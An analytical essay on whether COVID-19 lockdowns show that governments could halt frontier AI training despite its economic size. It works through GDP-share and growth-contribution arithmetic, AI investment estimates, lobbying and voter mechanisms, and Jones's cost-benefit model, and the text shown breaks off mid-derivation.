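# COVID-19 lockdowns as evidence on whether an industry can be too large to halt

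## What a halt to frontier AI and a lockdown each mean

Some people think AI companies are becoming so important to national economies that no government could afford to halt their work. Others point to the spring of 2020, when governments closed large parts of their own economies within weeks to slow the spread of COVID-19. They conclude that a government will accept very large economic costs if it believes it faces an emergency. A third group thinks governments acted late that spring and would find it hard to impose such closures again.

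These people often talk past one another, because "halt", "lockdown" and "share of the economy" can each mean several things.

### What a halt would stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies train them, using very large amounts of computing power. Training is the costly stage in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model performs well. The company can then run the finished model for customers for as long as it likes.

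A government could intervene at three points. It could ban the training of more capable systems and leave existing ones running. It could allow training but ban new releases, in which case a company's own staff could still use its new systems. Or it could order companies to switch off systems that people already rely on. A law firm that searches contracts with an AI assistant would lose the assistant under a switch-off order, but under a training ban it would keep the assistant and only go without a better version later.

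People who propose a halt generally mean a ban on training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone knows how to do it safely. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (elementary arithmetic operations), requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. It also restricts research into better training methods, since developers could otherwise use them to train more capable models with the same computing power.

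Existing systems stay in use under the draft, even those that took more computation to train than its limit allows. By the paper's estimate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using it, but nobody could legally train another model on that scale. A public statement that Scher and colleagues cite, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, likewise calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

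A halt is also narrower than a slowdown. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, used "slowing down" for a range of changes, including a general fall in AI funding, moving researchers to less risky projects, and halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Only the last of these is a halt, and in her example AI researchers agree to it among themselves. The comparison with 2020 requires a halt that a government imposes by law, and some idea of how long it would last. Scher and colleagues say it could last decades.

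If existing systems keep running, companies can keep selling them, so a halt would not cost the economy the AI industry's whole output. Anyone who quotes the size of the entire industry as the price of a halt is estimating the cost of an order to switch those systems off. A halt would directly threaten spending on the next generation of models, and whatever part of the data-centre boom depends on investors expecting that generation. That could still be a great deal of money, and Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

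### What counted as a lockdown

Eyawo, Viens and Ugoji (2021), in *Lockdowns and low- and middle-income countries*, point out that "lockdown" is not a technical term in public health or law and has no universally accepted definition. Writers have used it for everything from mild limits on gatherings to the confinement of whole cities. *Evaluating the efficiency of public policy measures against COVID-19* defines it more tightly as a set of "mandatory and indiscriminate measures" that limit social and economic life, and notes that people most often used the word to mean stay-at-home orders. The word "mandatory" is useful in this definition, but "indiscriminate" fits badly because most orders let essential businesses keep operating.

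For a comparison with AI, it makes sense to define a lockdown as a legal order, issued in 2020 or later, that closed businesses or told people to stay at home. This excludes people's own decisions to avoid restaurants out of fear, and official advice, which was common in the United States. In *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders*, Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues classified American orders as mandatory if they said people "must" or "shall" stay home, and as advisory if they said people "should". Between March and May 2020, 42 states and territories issued mandatory orders, eight issued only advisory ones, and six (Arkansas, Connecticut, Nebraska, North Dakota, Wyoming and American Samoa) issued neither. The mandatory orders covered 73 percent of American counties.

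Governments combined lockdowns with other measures. *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2023) describes the Oxford tracker, for which more than 1,500 volunteers recorded policies day by day in 185 countries and territories. Its list of restrictions includes school and workplace closures, cancelled public events, limits on gatherings, closed public transport, stay-at-home orders, limits on movement inside a country and controls on international travel. The volunteers graded each restriction by strictness. For schools, the scale ran from 0 (open more or less as before) to 3 (no face-to-face teaching at any level). A travel ban alone is not a lockdown in the legal sense given above, though the two usually came together.

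### January to May 2020

The Chinese government imposed the first lockdown, in Wuhan, on 23 January, suspending public transport and controlling movement in and out of the city. Nothing on that scale happened elsewhere for a month. According to the World Economic Forum's *Key milestones in the spread of the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), South Korea closed kindergartens and community centres in response to a surge in cases around 21 February, and Italy locked down several towns two days later. On 9 March the Italian government extended its restrictions to the whole country, and later that month it shut non-essential industry.

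The World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, according to Science News' *This COVID-19 pandemic timeline shows how fast the coronavirus took over*. Within about a day, President Trump had suspended travel from Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *Three months that changed the world* (2020) reports that he declared a national emergency on 13 March and that seven counties around San Francisco issued stay-at-home orders on 16 March, then the strictest in the country. A later Los Angeles Times timeline (2021) adds that Los Angeles announced on 13 March that it would close all its public schools, and that Spain went into a nationwide lockdown on 14 March. Puerto Rico issued the first territory-wide American order on 15 March, and California issued the first statewide one on 19 March. India locked down the entire country on 25 March.

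Nearly every government acted in the same fortnight. Hale and colleagues combine the tracker's grades into an index from 0 to 100, and almost all countries passed 50 in mid-to-late March. Most had brought in measures before recording ten deaths. Hale and colleagues call this a "copycat effect", in which officials with little information beyond news from China and northern Italy adopted similar measures at about the same time.

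The easing was more scattered. Alaska became the first American state to let its order lapse, on 24 April, and by the end of May most of the others had ended or softened theirs. Workplace rules lasted longer. The International Labour Organization (ILO) used the Oxford data to estimate that on 17 May, 20 percent of the world's workers lived in countries that still required all but essential workplaces to close, and another 69 percent in countries that required some to close. Those figures count all workers in a country where such rules applied anywhere, so the number whose own workplace was shut was smaller.

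### Share of GDP and contribution to growth

People who say AI is large may be referring to either of two measures, which can differ widely. One is its share of GDP, the part of a country's yearly output that the AI industry or AI spending accounts for. The other is its contribution to growth, the number of percentage points of GDP growth that come from AI spending.

Take an invented country with an output of 1,000, of which 10 is investment in AI. The share of GDP is 1 percent. The next year AI investment doubles to 20, while everything else grows from 990 to 1,000. Output is now 1,020, so the economy has grown by 2 percent. AI investment supplied 10 of the extra 20, which makes its contribution 1 percentage point, or half of all growth. Its share of GDP is still just under 2 percent. In simple cases like this one the arithmetic is:

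contribution to growth = last year's share of GDP × growth rate of the spending

Here that is 1 percent times 100 percent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American figures, explains a contribution as the growth that would have been missing if that type of spending had not changed. Its official formula, in BEA's *Estimating Methods*, also corrects for changes in prices.

Suppose a halt comes in the third year, and the rest of the economy again grows by 10. If AI investment stays at 20, it adds nothing to growth, and the economy grows by about 1 percent. If AI investment falls to zero, output drops from 1,020 to 1,010, a decline of about 1 percent. A halt that leaves existing systems in use would probably have an effect between these two. These calculations assume that nothing else changes, but in practice share prices and other investment might well fall too. They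 also ignore imports, which statisticians subtract when calculating GDP. If half of the extra 10 invested in the second year had been spent on chips made abroad, the net addition to output would have been 5.

The figures for 2020 need one more piece of arithmetic, since American statisticians usually report a quarter's change at an annual rate. BEA does this to make quarters and years easy to compare. The annual rate is the change that would result if the quarter's pace continued for four quarters:

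annual rate = ((this quarter's output ÷ last quarter's output)^4 − 1) × 100

If output falls from 100 to 90 in one quarter, three more quarterly falls of 10 percent would take it to 65.6, so the first quarter's fall is 34.4 percent at an annual rate. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Third Quarter 2020 (Second Estimate)* (2020) puts the American fall in the second quarter of 2020 at 9.0 percent, or 31.4 percent at an annual rate. Both figures are correct, but only the 9.0 percent figure measures how much output fell from the previous quarter. BEA avoids annual rates for corporate profits because they can mislead when a series is volatile, and the same caution should apply to a lockdown quarter.

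### Feasible and justified

Political feasibility is whether a government could adopt a measure, enforce it and keep it in force. These are separate conditions, as the American orders of 2020 show. Six states and territories never adopted even an advisory order. Wisconsin adopted a mandatory one, but the state's supreme court ruled it invalid. The records show less about enforcement, because Moreland and colleagues coded only the legal text of each order and the Oxford indices don't measure how well governments enforced their rules. The number of strict orders is therefore good evidence that governments could adopt them, but weaker evidence that they could make people obey.

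Whether a measure is feasible is a separate question from whether it is justified. Eyawo and colleagues ask separately whether a lockdown is feasible, effective and ethical. Many poorer countries imposed broad lockdowns in early 2020, so adopting them was feasible, but Eyawo and colleagues doubt that the benefits there outweighed the burdens, given how many people lacked clean water, savings or work they could do from home. Scher and colleagues think the danger from AI justifies the treaty they propose, and that it would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they say the political will does not exist. The lockdowns can help show whether a halt to AI is feasible, but not whether AI is dangerous enough to justify one.

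### Two forms of the threshold claim

The claim that AI is becoming too big to stop has a strong version and a weak one. The strong version is that once an industry exceeds some share of GDP, or of growth, halting it is politically impossible, however dangerous the government believes it to be. The weak version is that each increase in an industry's size makes a halt less likely, other things being equal.

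The strong form has to specify a threshold for size and how size is measured. In the invented country, AI investment was 2 percent of output and half of growth, so it could be far below a threshold for share of output and well above one for share of growth. Grace criticizes a similar view, which treats the economic incentive to build AI as omnipotent. She argues that real forces are finite, and lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution, including nuclear energy, gene drives and human cloning. Her list is decent evidence that the profit motive can be overcome, but weaker evidence that a large industry can be halted, because several of these technologies were barely industries when the restraint began.

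The lockdowns are a better test because the activity governments closed in 2020 was large. One clear case of a government deliberately stopping something larger than the supposed threshold would refute the strong form of the claim that an industry can be too large to halt. A defender could answer that closing restaurants for two months is a different kind of act from stopping an industry for decades. That answer is worth considering, but it depends on duration, so a defender who makes it has given up the idea that size settles the matter.

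The weak form is much harder to refute. Even if a government closes an enormous industry in an emergency, it might have closed a small one sooner or for longer. Testing this would require comparing industries of different sizes that looked about equally dangerous, and orders that shut dozens of industries on the same day are poor evidence for that. The weak form is also compatible with the view that an emergency can override economic cost, because a halt could become less likely each year as the industry grows but still be possible after a bad enough scare.

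## The view that AI is becoming too large to halt

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. In early May he wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He attributed 75 percent of first-quarter GDP growth to AI and thought the trend would probably continue. *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) reports that Sacks had already made much the same case in government. At a meeting with lawmakers and technology executives, he attacked efforts to slow AI, saying they would damage growth.

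In November 2025 he had given a narrower warning, that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession, and added, "We can't afford to go backwards." Some readers took this as a plea for a bailout of AI companies, which he denied. Asianet Newsable reported that he was relying on a Wall Street Journal article, and that the article put AI investment at nearly half of American GDP in the first half of 2025. Half of American GDP is about $15 trillion, and the correct figure was nearly half of GDP growth. Some other press reports made the same mistake.

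Sacks's two claims describe economic disruptions of very different sizes. A recession is a fall in output of perhaps a few percent, and readers can use published figures to check whether AI spending is large enough to cause one. "Halting the U.S. economy" is much harder to take literally.

### Pausing electricity in 1880

Sacks was talking about the current economy, but some opponents of a pause make a more ambitious argument about the future one. People who want a pause often say that they favour technology and growth in general and make an exception only for AI, because its dangers are unique. Their opponents reply that this position will become less credible as AI accounts for more of growth. They say that proposing to pause AI today is like proposing to pause electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but most of the others came to depend on it.

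The argument rests on simple models of economic growth, in which a shortage of workers limits how fast an economy can grow. If AI could do the work instead, companies could expand the workforce by building more computers, then use the extra output to build even more. Some of these models predict growth ten times faster than today's. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year is about 1.2 times its original size after ten years, while one that grows by 20 percent a year is about six times its original size. If the models are right, a ten-year halt could leave the economy at about a fifth of the size it would otherwise have reached.

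One reply is that a ban on training would leave existing AI systems in use, and companies might need years to find all the applications for them, in robotics for instance. But advanced robots also need training, which a limit on computing power would slow too.

The comparison with electricity has a more basic problem as an argument about size. Hardly anyone used electricity in 1880, so a government could have stopped it at almost no immediate cost. Even decades later it was a modest part of the economy. Slok, van Steenis and colleagues (2026), in *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*, put investment in electrification at an average of 0.5 percent of American GDP a year between 1905 and 1920. Their figure for AI between 2022 and 2029, which is partly a forecast, is 1.9 percent. The comparison gives a reason to think a pause would be a mistake, but it doesn't explain why a government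 couldn't impose one. A government would be unable to do so only if the cost fell on people who already expected it and had some influence over the government.

### What AI adds to growth now

Official statistics don't list AI separately, so analysts add up the types of spending that AI companies do a lot of. Bove reports that information processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points to growth of about 2 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Sacks's figure of 75 percent comes from these numbers.

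Had that spending stayed flat, the economy would have lost those 1.52 points:

2.00 − 1.52 = 0.48

Growth would have been about half a percent at an annual rate, or roughly 0.1 percent in the quarter itself, so the economy would have produced about as much as before. Even on these figures, Sacks was describing an end to most growth, while most of the economy would have continued.

The 1.52 points also include much that has nothing to do with AI, such as payroll software and drug companies' research. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), an American think tank, tried to allow for this in its briefing *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*. EPI uses a slightly wider set of categories, which also includes data-centre and power construction and makes up about 7.7 percent of GDP. These categories added an average of 0.4 points a year to growth from 2007 to 2019, before the AI boom,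 so EPI counts only their contribution above that amount as the effect of AI. Subtracting the same 0.4 from the figure for early 2026 leaves 1.12 points, which is still more than half of that quarter's growth.

Imports make a bigger difference, because statisticians subtract them from GDP. EPI guesses that a third or more of the equipment, by value, could be imported. If imports made up half of the 1.52 points and spending had stayed flat, GDP would have grown by about 1.2 percent instead of 0.48 percent.

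According to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, up from a first estimate of 3.4 percent. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the revision to consumer spending, software and the AI buildout. But in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn compared investment in computers and software with imports of computers and semiconductors and found that the two were about equal. On that accounting, the economy would still have grown at a rate of about 4.3 percent if both had stayed flat.

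Subtracting imports of AI equipment when calculating American GDP only cancels what the same equipment added under investment (or under stocks, if it is still in a warehouse). Some people have therefore been mistaken in concluding that AI is holding the economy back. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, a Russian newspaper report, cites an estimate that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the third quarter, and infers that AI investment is restraining growth.

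Chinn's method may also understate AI's contribution. It leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations. CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* also reports that Goldman Sachs thinks the investment statistics miss some of the semiconductors companies buy. If the import figures include those chips and the investment figures don't, the method subtracts too much.

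AI's share of recent growth could be anywhere from most of it to very little, depending on what one counts. Apollo, the investment firm where Slok is chief economist, put it at 65 percent over three quarters in *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, published shortly before BEA's revision. According to World Journal's Chinese-language report *封面故事／華爾街：AI投資熱潮降溫 衝擊經濟*, the forecasting firm Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added only about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and will add about the same in 2026.

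### If the spending collapsed

Flat spending is a mild scenario. In a harsher one, a halt scares investors and the whole data-centre boom stops within a year. The loss would then depend on AI's share of GDP.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). EPI's briefing equates $200 billion with 0.65 percent of GDP, which puts American GDP near $31 trillion and the four companies' plans at about 2.4 percent of it. With a fifth company included, the total could reach $828 billion, or 2.7 percent of GDP, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Both percentages are rough, because the companies build some of their data centres abroad and spend some of the money on things other than AI, and because the totals exclude other firms' AI spending.

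Share prices would fall too, and people who feel poorer spend less. According to EPI, American households own about $40 trillion of shares, at prices that are very high compared with company profits. In its example, prices fall by a quarter, closer to their usual level, and households lose $10 trillion. By the standard estimate, they would cut their spending by about two cents for each dollar lost, or $200 billion in total, which is 0.65 percent of GDP. EPI thinks the spending that comes from higher share prices has so far supported the economy more than the investment itself has.

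The table combines the two effects, using $730 billion of investment and three assumptions about imports. The last column also assumes that the rest of the economy keeps growing as it did in early 2026, after the same adjustment for imports.

| Part of AI spending that goes on imports | Direct loss, % of GDP | Loss including lower consumption | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 3.0 | −2.5% |
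| One third | 1.6 | 2.2 | −1.2% |
| Half | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.6% |

Output falls in every row, so Sacks's warning about a recession is reasonable, at least for a sudden and complete collapse. But the losses are much smaller than the fall in output in the second quarter of 2020 alone, which was about 7.9 percent according to revised official figures (estimated at 9.0 percent at the time).

A ban on training would probably do less damage than this, since companies would still need data centres to run the systems they already have. Capital Economics estimates that a fall of 10 percent a year in AI spending would directly reduce growth by about 0.1 points. If the effect is proportional, halving the spending would reduce growth by about half a point, and ending it would reduce growth by one point, slightly less than the figure in the last row of the table. Capital Economics, like EPI, expects lower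 consumption to be the larger problem.

The table leaves out some effects that would make a collapse worse. Builders who lose their jobs would spend less in local shops, and lenders might lose money on data centres that nobody wants, although EPI saw little sign of dangerous borrowing when it looked. The table also leaves out the government's response, for which EPI recommends the usual recession remedies of lower interest rates and payments to struggling families. The boom has also taken workers and credit from other industries, some of which would recover if it ended. Housing investment fell by 3.3 percent in the first estimate for the third quarter, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, blames competition from data centres. But a recovery in housing would help little in the first few months, because electricians can't move from data centres to housing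 estates that nobody has started building.

### How economic costs become political resistance

None of this yet prevents a government from acting. An industry's size matters politically if it gives people the reasons and the means to oppose a halt.

The most general reason is the fear of recession. Voters tend to punish governments for recessions, and a president who ordered a halt would find it hard to blame anyone else for the one that followed. The blame would also come early, because the lost output would appear in the statistics within months, while voters would never see a disaster that the halt had prevented.

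Share prices would react even faster, possibly before the order took effect. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, investors began to worry about tighter regulation and moratoriums on data centres. AI shares fell around the world, according to NDTV Profit's *At 3.6% Of US GDP, The AI Boom Is Bigger Than Dotcom*, and the South Korean market, which depends heavily on AI, lost 16.2 percent over the month. Goldman Sachs thought the election posed only limited risks to AI investment. If the prospect of regulation can do this, household wealth might fall while a government was still drafting a serious halt. Households seem to be relying on that wealth. In The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, the economist Dean Baker notes that consumption was growing at an annual rate of 3.8 percent, although total wages had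 risen by only 0.6 percent in a year after inflation. He thinks richer households are spending their stock market gains.

Jobs and local taxes would give people who own no shares a reason to oppose a halt. The American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, counted nearly 2,800 data centres that companies had announced or begun building in the United States. It expects them to create 4.7 million temporary jobs and nearly 700,000 permanent ones. Even by this interested party's estimate, most of the jobs are temporary. Bove cites researchers at the Brookings Institution who found that the local benefits of a large data centre decline substantially once construction ends. Resistance over jobs might therefore be strongest at the height of the building boom and weaken afterwards, even if the industry's share of GDP kept rising. As for taxes, a county could still tax a finished data centre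 during a ban on training, and would lose mainly the revenue it expected from sites not yet built.

Lobbying depends on how much money a few companies have and how much they stand to lose. Five companies may invest $828 billion this year, and one thousandth of that, more than $800 million, would be a very large lobbying budget. They would have strong reason to spend it, because a halt would threaten their whole strategy. The people who would benefit from a halt are far more numerous, but each has less at stake in the next vote, and most have no lobbyist. Lobbying is probably the mechanism that depends least on share of GDP, since a much smaller industry could fight just as hard if its profits were large and only a few firms shared them.

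Customers could also resist a halt if they could no longer work without AI. Company accounts show little sign of this so far. Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* puts the financial payoff for American companies outside technology at zero. But a firm can come to depend on a system before it makes any money from it. An insurer that has dismissed its claims staff needs the software that replaced them, whether or not the change was profitable. It could still keep that software under a ban on training new models. Such reliance would mainly hinder an order to switch systems off, though it could make any restraint harder as it deepens.

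These mechanisms make a good case for the weak form of the claim, that each increase in AI's size makes a halt less likely. They don't all grow at the same rate as AI's share of GDP, and some may peak and decline. But a government would very likely find a halt harder today than in 2019, when hardly anyone's savings depended on AI.

### Where the threshold would be

The strong form of this view requires a threshold, a share of growth above which AI would be too large to halt. Sacks says AI accounted for 75 percent of growth, a figure for one quarter, but he doesn't give a threshold. Those who compare AI with electricity don't give one either.

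Share of growth would be a strange basis for a threshold because it depends so much on how the rest of the economy is doing. On the figures Brown uses, the American economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, so any type of spending that added 0.2 points would have accounted for 100 percent of growth. If 75 percent were the limit, a halt would have been impossible in the first quarter of 2026 and, on Chinn's accounting, possible again by the third.

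Share of GDP is steadier, but it can rise while the contribution to growth falls. Goldman Sachs expects AI spending to climb from an annual rate of over $900 billion at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion a year later, nearly 4 percent of the economy. It also expects AI to add only 0.6 percentage points to growth in 2027, or 0.2 excluding semiconductors. Measuring size by share of GDP would therefore suggest that AI is becoming much harder to halt, while using its contribution to growth could suggest that 2026 was the worst time to halt it.

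AI's share of the economy may not keep rising. FitzGerald (2026), in *I've done some sums*, estimates that AI companies would need annual revenue of about 6 percent of American GDP by 2032 to earn back what they are spending, and doubts they can get it. If they did, AI would be far more deeply embedded in the economy than it is now. Otherwise, investors would probably end the boom themselves, leaving a much smaller industry for any government that later wanted to halt it.

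EPI comes closer than Sacks to deriving a threshold, but its threshold is for a recession. It adds the extra investment to the extra consumption, rounds both up generously, and gets close to 1 percent of GDP. EPI says that losing that much quickly could be almost enough to push the economy into a recession. To conclude that a halt is impossible at that size, one would also have to assume that no government will knowingly cause a recession, however great the danger it is trying to avoid.

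## The view that an emergency can override economic size

In the spring of 2020 many governments knowingly risked a recession because they feared that letting the virus spread would be worse. A government that orders every restaurant in a state to close must expect restaurants to lose money and lay off staff. People who think a government could halt AI despite its share of GDP rely mainly on this precedent. They needn't believe that a halt is likely or wise.

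### What the United States lost in 2020

American GDP fell 9.0 percent in the second quarter of 2020 (31.4 percent at an annual rate). According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised), and GDP by Industry* (2020), 20 of 22 industry groups shrank. Only the finance and insurance industry group and the federal government grew.

The worst losses were in arts, entertainment, recreation, accommodation and food services, a group that runs from restaurants and hotels to theatres and stadiums. Its output fell at an annual rate of 91.5 percent, which sounds as if nine-tenths of it disappeared. In fact its output, adjusted for inflation and expressed as a yearly amount, went from $678.7 billion to $366.6 billion:

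366.6 ÷ 678.7 = 0.540

0.540^4 = 0.085

The group's output fell 46 percent in one quarter, a rate that would compound to 91.5 percent over a year. This took 6.6 percentage points off annualized GDP growth, about a fifth of the total fall, although the group had produced only 4.2 percent of GDP at the end of 2019.

| Industry group | Share of GDP, end of 2019 | Fall in the quarter | Fall at an annual rate | Points off GDP growth, annual rate |
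|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts, recreation, accommodation and food | 4.2% | 46.0% | 91.5% | 6.58 |
| Transportation and warehousing | 3.3% | 23.0% | 64.8% | 2.56 |
| Health care and social assistance | 7.5% | 15.1% | 48.1% | 4.00 |
| Durable goods manufacturing | 6.1% | 13.2% | 43.3% | 2.84 |
| Retail trade | 5.4% | 8.9% | 31.2% | 1.75 |
| Information | 5.3% | 1.7% | 6.8% | 0.29 |

Health care shrank by 15 percent in the middle of a pandemic, mostly because outpatient care fell. The information industry, the group in the table most like today's AI companies, hardly shrank.

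Jobs came back slowly. Bloomberg's *Leisure, Hospitality Fared Worst in U.S. Second-Quarter Slump* reported that, according to the payroll company ADP, private employment in September 2020 was still more than 10 million below its pre-pandemic level. Firms had added 749,000 jobs that month, and at that pace they would have needed more than a year to replace the rest.

Output recovered, so the loss looks smaller when measured over a longer period. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts it at nearly 4 percent of GDP in the United States and many other economies. Government orders caused only part of this loss, since many frightened people would have stayed home anyway.

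AI is small compared with the output lost in 2020. The four big technology companies plan to invest about 2.4 percent of American GDP in 2026, including imported equipment, which is roughly a quarter of the 9.0 percent that the economy lost in three months of 2020. Output from restaurants, hotels and entertainment alone fell by half between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, a loss of about 2.1 percent of GDP, nearly as much as the companies' planned investments.

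Comparing jobs supports the same conclusion. The American Edge Project's forecasts for data centres add up to about 5.4 million jobs, while in September 2020, after months of recovery, the United States still had 10 million fewer jobs than before the pandemic.

### The argument in steps

The case for thinking that an emergency can override economic size has five premises:

1. In 2020 governments ordered closures that they knew would be very costly.
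2. They did so because they believed they faced an emergency.
3. The closures stopped at least as much economic activity, as a share of GDP, as a halt to frontier AI would stop today.
4. A government could come to believe that frontier AI is an emergency at least as serious as the pandemic.
5. A government that accepts an economic loss in one emergency could accept a similar loss in another that it considers at least as serious.

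Therefore, AI's present share of GDP does not make a halt politically impossible.

The claim about the size of the closures is fairly secure. Even if a halt removed the whole 2.4 percent of GDP, government orders would need to have caused only a little over a quarter of the 9.0 percent fall for the closures to match that loss.

But that comparison leaves out how long the losses last. A loss of 9.0 percent for one quarter is about 2.3 percent of a year's output. A halt that cost 2.4 percent of GDP would exceed that in its first year and might continue for decades. The yearly loss should shrink as builders and engineers find other work, though nobody knows how quickly. A government that accepted the losses of 2020 showed that it would bear a large loss for a short time, which is weaker evidence that it would bear a moderate loss with no end date.

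The premise that one emergency is a guide to another is the easiest to attack. Governments might treat a pandemic and an AI emergency differently because of who would lose money, whether people were already dying, or whether a rival state would stop too. The argument also depends on a government becoming convinced of the danger, and the economic figures can't show whether that would happen.

### A dilemma for the threshold

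The closures of 2020 are a problem for the claim that an industry above a certain share of GDP is impossible to halt. If the threshold is 3 percent, the claim is false, because restaurants, hotels and entertainment produced 4.2 percent of GDP and governments closed much of that group anyway. If the threshold is 5 percent, those closures are no counterexample, but AI investment is well below the threshold and would still be below it at the end of 2027 if Goldman Sachs is right to expect nearly 4 percent. Raising the threshold further would let AI grow even more before it became too large to halt.

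A few giant AI companies may well be able to lobby much harder than thousands of small restaurants, but lobbying power depends more on concentrated money than on share of GDP.

A better objection is that size should be measured by contribution to growth. Restaurants, hotels and entertainment supplied only 0.06 percentage points of the 2.2 percent growth in 2019, so closing them doesn't show that a government would close the industry responsible for most of its growth. But the fall in output in 2020 wiped out far more than a year's growth. Even on the figures Sacks used, the economy would have kept growing slowly in early 2026 if AI spending had stayed flat. A government that can tolerate a deep recession can presumably tolerate slow growth, at least for a while.

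The lockdowns are consistent with the weaker claim that greater size makes a halt less likely. Suppose that after a certain kind of scare, governments would halt an industry worth 1 percent of GDP nine times out of ten, and one worth 4 percent five times out of ten. Size would matter a great deal, but someone who saw governments halt the larger industry once couldn't tell whether the chance had been five in ten or nine in ten.

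### How supporters of a pause use the comparison

In online discussions, supporters of a pause have compared what is unknown about AI now with what was unknown about the virus in early 2020. There weren't enough tests then to tell who was infected, so the safest course was to keep everyone apart. Later, with testing and contact tracing (finding the people an infected person has met), only those who had been near a case needed to isolate. Supporters think AI is still at the stage before testing, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous the next system will be or which safety methods will work. They therefore favour halting everything until researchers know more.

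A crude measure such as a lockdown can be sensible at first, while better tests are being developed. In 2020, scientists knew what a test had to detect, and officials could expect to have more tests within months. An AI halt would lack these advantages, and there is no comparable estimate of how long it would take to develop a trustworthy test for dangerous AI.

Supporters of an AI pause accept that it could mean giving up more than the lockdowns did, because it would delay whatever benefits more advanced AI might bring. But they argue that it would also prevent greater harm, since they think AI could kill everyone. This argument mainly supports the view that a halt is justified. It helps make a halt feasible only if enough voters and officials agree about the danger.

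Supporters of this view also point to how quickly many people went from doubt to action in 2020 once the evidence was overwhelming. One supporter puts the shift at about two weeks, which fits the dates of the lockdowns fairly well. Supporters conclude that they should prepare a detailed plan now, so that a government can use it when opinion shifts.

That is sensible advice, partly because AI differs from the pandemic. Everyone already knew what an infectious disease was, and officials could copy measures from China and Italy. Before the public could demand a halt to AI, people would have to take very advanced AI seriously as a near-term possibility, believe it might be catastrophic, and see a pause as a real option. Supporters themselves say that most people have not yet reached these conclusions.

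In a mid-2026 online discussion, *AI pause the case for ASAP*, one participant could imagine the United States shutting down domestic AI development very rapidly after a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to change minds but short of catastrophe. The participant thought the government could get perhaps 80 percent of the way by telling the big American companies to stop, then work out the details later, and cited recent controls on Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, as a sign that the government can act fast. Another participant objected that stopping public releases while development continues is in many ways worse than useless.

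One participant in the discussion argued that capital runs America and that the companies would never stop their research. Another asked whether the companies would carry on if President Trump sent thousands of federal agents to their headquarters and had judges dissolve them. That question is about enforcing an order, and a few large companies are easier to police than hundreds of thousands of restaurants. But the first participant doubted that a government beholden to capital would ever give the order.

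The most useful point for feasibility is that a temporary ban on training would barely disturb most people's daily lives, whereas lockdowns kept people from their friends, schools and jobs. It could still lower share prices, which people with retirement accounts would certainly notice.

### Jones's calculation

Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the response to COVID-19 to calculate how much it would be worth spending to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade or so is at least 0.3 percent too.

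He starts from the value that American regulators put on preventing a death, about $10 million. This isn't a price at which anyone would agree to die. It means, for example, that a safety rule costing 100,000 people $100 each is worth having if it can be expected to save one life. For a 1 percent risk of death, the calculation is:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

Avoiding the risk would be worth $100,000 per person, more than annual American GDP per person of about $85,000. But the $100,000 represents the value of decades of remaining life, and people could spread the payments over time. Jones suggests that spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year could be appropriate if the disaster would come in 10 to 20 years. This range doesn't account for how well the spending works.

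By the same method, avoiding a 0.3 percent risk of death from COVID-19 would be worth $30,000 per person, but 4 percent of GDP is only about $3,400 per person. Americans therefore gave up about a ninth of what the method would have justified for removing the risk completely. They didn't remove it, since the 1.3 million American deaths that Jones cites happened despite everything people did. The mortality rate therefore doesn't show how many lives giving up 4 percent of GDP saved.

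To take account of effectiveness, Jones builds a model with one typical person, who divides an income *y* between ordinary consumption and spending *x* on safety. At the end of a period there is a single chance, δ(*x*), that everyone dies, and more spending makes it smaller. The person chooses *x* to maximize

u(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption now, and β*V* is the value of life after the period, discounted because it lies in the future. The best choice is to keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would if the person consumed it. Jones rearranges this condition into a formula for *s*, the share of income to spend:

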